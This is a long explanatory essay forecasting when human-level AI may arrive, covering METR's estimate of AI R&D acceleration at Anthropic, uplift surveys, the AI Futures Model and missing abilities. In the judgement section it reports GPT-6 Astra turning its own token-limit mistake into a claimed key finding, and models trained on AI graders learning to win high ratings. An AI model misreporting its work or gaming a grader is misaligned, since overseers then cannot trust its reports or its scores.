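AI models that can't yet meet an employer's standard may still bring human-level AI closer by helping AI researchers work faster. Faster research produces better models, which speed up research further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that, under some economic models, this loop could compress many years of progress into months.

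Whether AI's help makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each generation of models makes researchers twice as fast as the one before, and the first takes 12 months to build. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the second takes six months and the third three, and any number of generations fit into 24 months. But researchers tend to use up the easy ideas first. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the first three take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, so progress still accelerates. If each needs three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows. AI still shortens the wait in that case, because without it the three generations would take 12, 36 and 108 months.

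### Timing developers and asking them

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. AI made the developers about 20% slower on average, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster (Kwa, 2026).

The slowdown no longer describes current AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its newer data suggest recent models do speed up work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) quotes METR's new result as an uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks the true figure is higher. Some developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they might have had to work without it. Many now also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task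 is a poor measure of how much they get done. METR therefore considers this kind of trial unreliable.

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's judgement of their own speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. They reported a larger gain in speed, with a median of threefold. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

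In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as programming. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and how hard it is for people to judge such gains accurately.

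Code output can be measured without asking for anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa converts this figure into a gain in overall output using the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and the other half of their work has not sped up, their output has risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

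Some of the extra code may not be useful. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has risen only about 4.4-fold and researchers' output about twofold. The researchers may also be writing programs that nobody needs, because AI makes writing them easy and fun. Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5, but some of his METR colleagues disagree.

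### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's overall pace matters more for the date than its programmers' speed. On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of that pace. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, including measurements from training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

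METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the estimate covers only "well specified tasks". METR is unsure how far it applies to other work.

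The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration would not be real, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

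It is also unclear how much of the acceleration is a one-time jump and how much is a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. If human-level AI is four years away at the old pace, a single jump worth six months leaves three and a half years, but growth that stays 1.63 times as fast leaves less than two and a half.

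AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's help. The 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's index roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. It thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

Outsiders cannot check this guess. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which forecasters most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence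 had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic also raised its own assessment of the speed-up during 2026. In April it said AI's effect on its progress was "well short" of a lasting doubling. By late September, according to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the fastest earlier pace that is plausibly caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Anthropic's progress therefore seems likely to have accelerated, though the size and cause of the acceleration are much less certain.

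### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much, starting from effective compute. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Suppose training compute grows by *c* doublings a year and algorithms improve by *a* doublings a year, so that effective compute grows by *c* + *a*. To double this total while *c* stays the same, algorithms must improve by

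2(*c* + *a*) − *c* = 2*a* + *c*

doublings a year, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times the old rate. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, this comes to 3. With 3.6-fold yearly growth in compute and the sixfold yearly gain from algorithms that Ho and colleagues estimated, it is 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which the two count equally, so

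algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5.

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour must be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Then Cotra allows for diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips as ideas became harder to find. At twice the pace, they use up ideas twice as fast, but the number of people grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution must keep rising to maintain that pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the labour speed-up may need to be about tenfold.

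Cotra compares this to a company where every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside, so even their thinking and reading are ten times faster. That is different from having ten times as many researchers.

The result depends heavily on METR's original estimate. The table shows the result for other values of that estimate, using the growth rates of 3.6 and 6 and leaving out diminishing returns.

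| Overall pace, compared with before | Required pace of algorithmic progress | Required speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, low end of METR's range | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.4 times, with all developers' models | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.7 times, counting only AI's share | 2.2 times | 4.8 times |
| 2 times, METR's main estimate | 2.7 times | 7.4 times |
| 3 times, high end of METR's range | 4.4 times | 20 times |

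The row for 1.7 is based on 80% of a doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. METR's uncertainty about the pace becomes an almost ninefold uncertainty about labour. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to her figure of 10. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 2025 trial showed how badly people can misjudge their own speed. The calculation could also just as easily have given 3 or 20.

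Kwa's calculation in July also gave a lower answer than Cotra's. Using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, he gave labour a share of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so doubling the pace would take a labour speed-up of 2^(1/0.55), or 3.5. The answers differ mainly because Cotra also requires algorithmic progress to make up for training compute, which has not accelerated. Kwa's slightly larger share for labour explains little of the gap.

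### Could experiments hold the research back?

If AI makes researchers ten times faster but they have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments, much of the gain may be lost. The formula with equal shares assumes that more labour can always make up for less compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If it cannot, compute limits how much AI's labour can help.

Suppose instead that labour and compute are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 rather than the 1 that the Cobb–Douglas function assumes. If the two still have equal weight, making labour *L* times as fast speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2*L*/(*L* + 1). Tenfold labour then gives a speed-up of 1.8, a hundredfold gives 1.98, and no amount gives more than 2. Amdahl's law sets the same limit when half of a job cannot be sped up.

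In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research. Their main calculation suggested that the two substitute well for each other. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to improve leading models, they found that extra labour was almost useless without more compute. They had too little data to show which result is right. How well labour can replace compute is probably the largest theoretical disagreement about the feedback loop.

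METR's assessment is indirect evidence about whether the speedup has a limit. If AI has made algorithms improve 2.2 to 2.7 times as fast, as the middle rows of the table suggest, then the version with a limit of 2 is wrong. But if the true overall pace is only 1.4 times the old one, the assessment doesn't rule that version out. There might also be a limit above 2 that hasn't been reached yet. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

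The date depends heavily on the size of the limit. Suppose human-level AI is five years away at the pace before October 2025. If the pace stays at 1.4 times that, the wait is about three years and seven months. If it stays at twice the old pace, the wait is two and a half years. If it is twice the old pace now and keeps doubling every year, the wait is about 17 months.

Cotra takes compounding seriously and says that simply extending it would bring superintelligence within a year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now also expects that automating AI research would compress a great deal of progress into a single year. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. But AI research still depends on people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to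 the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers at Anthropic described only "signs of life" that it might do so soon.

Evidence from other companies is also scarce. Naam pointed out that progress on OpenAI's real work has been slow, which may mean that OpenAI is behind Anthropic in using AI for research, or that tests with clear answers make the acceleration at both companies look greater than it is.

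### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has built the feedback loop into a computer model that forecasts dates. The model first estimates how much effective compute is needed to reach the Automated Coder, the project's milestone for programming. Before that milestone, it combines the work of human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

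Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run. The value of those experiments depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try and learning from the results. Better taste and more experiments improve algorithms faster. This raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste. After the Automated Coder, research taste is the main thing left to automate. Once AI has enough of it, the model reaches the milestone for research, the Superhuman AI Researcher.

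The model previously estimated the compute needed for an Automated Coder from METR's time horizons. By August 2026, its developers thought the required horizon and the shape of the trend were too uncertain to rely on that method alone, so they added two more, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift. They prefer the uplift method because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

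Lifland and colleagues also give a simple version of the uplift method, which needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Daniel Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19 to reach the Automated Coder. That takes log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings, or about 21 months, which puts its arrival in May 2028.

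The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4, as Anthropic staff reported | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2, top of METR's trial result | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, bottom of METR's trial result | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
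| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32, the full model's middle value | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Even if current uplift were only 1.04, which METR itself considers too low, the date would move by less than two years. The doubling time is harder to defend. Anthropic staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its release date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

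The estimated doubling time is still correct if staff always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor, but it is too short if their enthusiasm has grown as the models have improved. With a doubling time of ten months, the Automated Coder would not arrive until early 2030.

The simple version leaves out the loop because its constant doubling time assumes that AI's help doesn't make uplift grow faster. In the full model, doublings take less time as automation advances. But it also includes the time needed to train a new AI before its better algorithms can help anyone, a step added in August that makes very fast progress less likely. The model doesn't include AI's help in designing and making chips, which could speed things up, and it assumes that training data will improve as fast as algorithms do, which might not happen.

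In February 2026, METR published a simpler, related model, also by Kwa, which it describes as forecasting near-full automation of AI research. The model uses deliberately cautious assumptions. It leaves out research taste and assumes that people will always have some work left to do. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research was late 2032, three years after Kokotajlo's median at the time for the Automated Coder, partly because automating 99% of research is harder than automating coding. Still, the model suggests that AI could automate nearly all AI research within several years even if it never develops superhuman taste. Kwa built the model before the Anthropic assessment, so its date does not reflect the acceleration that METR found.

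### The authors' changing dates

The forecasters who built the model have moved their dates both later and earlier. When they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, meaning Top-Expert-Dominating AI, was 2028. By November 2025 it had moved to about 2030. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030 in the earlier forecast. During 2026 their dates moved earlier, as the medians for the Automated Coder show.

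| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Not given |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Not given |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April change came partly from measurements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut its estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 after METR revised its tasks and tested new models. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that lower requirement alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

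In August Kokotajlo drew some confidence from getting almost the same date with the horizon, uplift and revenue methods. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have been biased without realising it. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's ranges also differ far more than their medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070.

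Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their minds more than any other evidence. They took it to mean that AI had sped up overall progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. At that time, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now all the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their milestone for cognitive work in general, will arrive before 2028.

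They used several methods to reach these dates.

| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
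| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The date from the last method depends heavily on a single number. The method runs the model many times with different assumptions and keeps only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the few runs that remain, AI research accelerates quickly, so they give early dates. When the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the date moved later.

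The model may have been too cautious, as the authors think. But the measurement is uncertain, and the model gave such a result less than a 4% chance, so the measurement may also be too high. METR's own range goes down to 1.3, even before allowing for causes other than AI. A forecaster who puts some trust in both the model and the measurement should expect a speed-up below 1.7 and a date later than February 2027. The other methods do give later dates, but they use much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 shouldn't count as five separate confirmations.

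All the November dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The August forecasts similarly assumed that AI companies would go as fast as technically feasible. The forecasters are urging the companies to slow down, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their dates are therefore estimates of when such AI could arrive if nobody chooses to delay it, and anyone who expects a serious slowdown should give a later date.

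## Which human abilities are still missing, and how long might they take?

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 assume that AI will soon have every ability that cognitive work requires. Many AI researchers doubt that today's methods can produce them all. AI won't reach human level until it has all of them, however fast some of them improve.

The figure that doubters quote most often comes from the *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. These answers don't show when the respondents expect AGI, because a researcher who expects somebody to find the missing idea by 2029 could give the same answer as one who expects to wait until 2100.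 "Current approaches" is also vague. When AAAI published the results in March 2025, companies had only recently begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, and some respondents may have had in mind only bigger models that predict text.

The abilities that critics most often call missing are learning on the job, learning from few examples, judgement and physical skill.

### Learning on the job

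A language model learns during training by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights, which companies usually freeze before release. The released model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, but it keeps nothing after a session unless the surrounding software saves notes. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words. If an employee reads, writes and hears 30,000 words a day, the window holds 25 working days of experience.

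The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works, but training a neural network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. A single job also provides very little data compared with what models are usually trained on.

In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, compared working with such a model to teaching the saxophone to a line of pupils who each play once and leave, so that the teacher can only write better notes for the next one. At the time, he expected AI to learn on the job as easily as a person by about 2032, but he now expects much faster progress once AI automates AI research.

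Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AI agents needed about another decade of work, partly because they couldn't retain what they learned. Four months later he said that coding agents had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since. His view of AI programming had changed a lot, but a better coding agent still has the fault he described if it can't retain what it learns.

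Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in September 2025 that language models are the wrong starting point, because they imitate what people write and don't learn from the results of their own actions. Yet he has long given human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040.

METR found that maintainers worked 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors, which gives a rough idea of how much learning on the job is worth. If general skill can make up for missing experience, a model needs a time horizon 5 to 18 times longer. That is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at four months per doubling. This estimate is probably optimistic, because some of what an experienced employee knows is not written down anywhere and a clever newcomer can't deduce it.

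### Learning from few examples

Developers train leading language models on more than ten trillion words. A person hears and reads perhaps 200 million before adulthood, about 50,000 times fewer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, counts the data differently. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and its optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second. That makes

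16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. On this count children do not learn from little data. They learn from richer data, and LeCun concludes that AI needs to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video. In March 2024 he thought human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more, but by that October he was saying several years, if not a decade. He has since left Meta to start a company that builds such systems.

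François Chollet, an AI researcher, has done the most to turn this complaint into a test. In 2019 he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games, and the score depends partly on how many moves the solver needs compared with people.

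*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the latest scores, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved in November. The table compares them with earlier results.

| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0%, 2020 | 87.5%, December 2024 | More than four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 | 18 months |
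| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, November 2026 | 8 months |

AI has proved able to solve such puzzles, and each test remained difficult for a much shorter time than the one before. In 2025, Chollet himself cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to new problems while working on them.

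It is less clear how far the scores reflect general ability. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and five months later the released o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, but a month later no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. People could solve all three. A general ability to learn new rules should have carried over better from one test to the next, so some of each rise must have come from getting used to one kind of puzzle. A high score on the next ARC test on the day it appears, before any company can prepare for it, would therefore be stronger evidence of general ability than 100% on the present one.

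The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between steps. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about seven points more than the 63% that Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) gave for GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Much of the remaining shortfall was apparently due to memory, and engineers could fix it from outside the model. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that notes and better software will be enough, although the memory has to last only as long as one game.

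Similarly, models have improved quickly at video games but still play well below expert level. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20% of runs, against an estimated 85% for top players. GPT-6 Astra also wins 35% of runs at the hardest difficulty of the sequel, against about 95% for top players. Models know much less about the sequel, which came out in 2026, so the skill does carry over to a newer game.

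### Judgement on open-ended work

Unlike puzzles, much professional work has no right answer. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs by giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee gets, and one attempt without help.

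*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that work by the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee, and the ones they met may have been the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included far too much information, although it had plenty of examples to copy.

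None of the models in Hong's November test met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index.

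"None on any task" understates what AI can do. Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops the tasks AI can do, it will keep showing failures on the tasks that remain, even as AI improves.

The average scores are also a poor guide to how soon AI will pass. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 65% it meets all ten about once in 74 attempts. At 82% it does so 14% of the time, and it needs about 93% to have an even chance. Most of the rise in the average therefore comes before the model passes many tasks, and it may then pass a large number within a short time. If the two tests are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points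 between reports less than a month apart. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed at all of them. He expected that it would no longer fail by the end of the decade.

Research is the open-ended work that most affects when human-level AI will arrive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That paper's technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of its improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. But this is a single discovery, and the techniques in most human research papers would also fall short of one that someone chose because it worked.

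In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This supports the claim that there is a gap, but to show that it is growing, they would need to measure both kinds of performance more than once. They plan to repeat the tests regularly. Other evidence suggests that AI is also improving at open-ended work. For example, METR's ratings of how well models design evaluations rose within a year.

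AI has also improved at freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects on which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' post cites a best result of 2.5% on 240 projects, with 1.7% for GPT-5. The Center says the newest models automate substantially more.

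Judgement may come later than mathematics or programming because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. A research plan needs a human reader, which is slow and expensive. Companies can use another model as the grader, but the model being trained then learns to produce whatever the grader rates highly. Mowshowitz thinks this has happened to GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems and seems very good at getting high ratings from AI graders, but has trouble working out what the user wants. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If such models do the grading, more training could make this fault worse.

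Some users still think that AI is close to human level. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. They may also be harder to fix, because a developer who can't say what is wrong with a piece of work can't easily write a test for it.

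Kapoor and his co-authors give no date for human-level AI. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects on society to come slowly. If AI speeds up the discovery of drugs, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, had made a similar argument, comparing AI with electricity and the internet. This argument about adoption is not a reason to expect human-level AI later, but the doubts Kapoor and his co-authors have about open-ended research are, because they bear on whether AI can automate its own development.

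### Physical skill

In the 1980s Hans Moravec and others noticed that computers could do well at draughts or intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. To explain this paradox, Moravec argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and seems hard to us only because we are not very good at it.

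Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, is among the most pessimistic about how long robots will take to match human dexterity. In a September 2025 essay, he pointed out that the human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and that robot makers have no large store of touch data to train on, whereas the makers of language models had plenty of text. He expects robots to remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

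How long it takes to collect that data depends mostly on the number of robots, so a forecast for robotics depends on factories as well as research. Suppose a robot needs 50,000 times as much experience as a child, the same ratio as for words, to reach the skill of a four-year-old. That is 50,000 times 16,000 hours, or 800 million hours. Ten thousand robots working day and night would need about nine years, but a million robots that shared what they learned would need about a month. The ratio for movement could be very different, and this estimate assumes that somebody has found a method that can learn from the data.

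Most of the tests that forecasters use leave out physical work, so even if Brooks is right about 2036, that would not delay the date when AI passes those tests.

### Erdil's case for decades

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, also applied Moravec's paradox to office work. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he put the median date for full automation of remote work at around 2045, about 20 years away. His argument has three premises.

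He denies that any existing trend requires AI to automate everything within two or three years. This was reasonable in April 2025, but METR's time horizons have since grown faster than their long-run trend. A forecaster can still accept every measurement and reject the early date, because nobody knows how long a time horizon human-level AI needs.

Erdil also thinks it unlikely that there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. This is probably the premise on which he and Daniel Kokotajlo differ most. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is evidence against Erdil's view, but it isn't decisive, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still stop the acceleration.

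Finally, he expects Moravec's paradox to cause serious problems once companies deploy AI agents widely. Skills that people hardly notice, such as keeping track of a situation or realising that something looks odd, may be as old as walking and as hard to build. GPT-6 Astra's failure to notice that its own settings had ruined an experiment is a good example.

The premise about software matters most. If AI makes research four times as fast, 20 years of work at the 2025 pace takes five, even if every missing skill is as hard as Erdil believes. Without that speed-up, the wait depends heavily on how many skills are missing. Suppose there are four, each with an even chance of arriving within five years and the same chance of arriving in any year until it does. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all four within five years is 1 in 16, and the median wait for the last one is about 13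 years. If a single discovery would supply all four, the median is five years. So when critics each name a different missing ability and give it five or ten years, their estimates together may imply a longer wait than any of them states.

### Abilities once called out of reach

Critics have a poor record of predicting what AI will not be able to do. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before one beat people at Go, but it took 19. In January 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text alone, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody writes that down. OpenAI's models could answer such questions before the end of the year. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

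These predictions often fail because people judge what is possible by the methods they know. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who assumed in 2013 that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency. Later methods let machines learn from data instead.

But people have also underestimated how long AI would take to gain an ability. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists, partly because reading scans is only part of the job. The list of overturned predictions is also a biased sample. It includes Go because AI learned to play it, but omits abilities that critics called difficult in 1970 and that AI still lacks.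 The record is a good reason to distrust the word "never", but it is little help in predicting whether a particular ability will take two years or fifteen.

Tests of the missing abilities themselves would give better evidence. To test judgement, experts could compare work by AI and by people on new tasks each time, without knowing which is which. To test learning on the job, an employer could keep an AI in the same job for six months, with no help from its developers and no change of model, and see whether it makes fewer mistakes in the last month than in the first. Almost every published test, including Epoch's, instead gives the model a fresh start on every task.

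## Could chips, electricity, data or deliberate pacing delay it?

Even if somebody already has the ideas needed for human-level AI, companies need chips, electricity and data to build it. On present figures, a shortage of these would probably delay it by months or a few years. A lasting international agreement to go slowly could delay it by decades.

### Chips

Epoch AI tracks the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. That total grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

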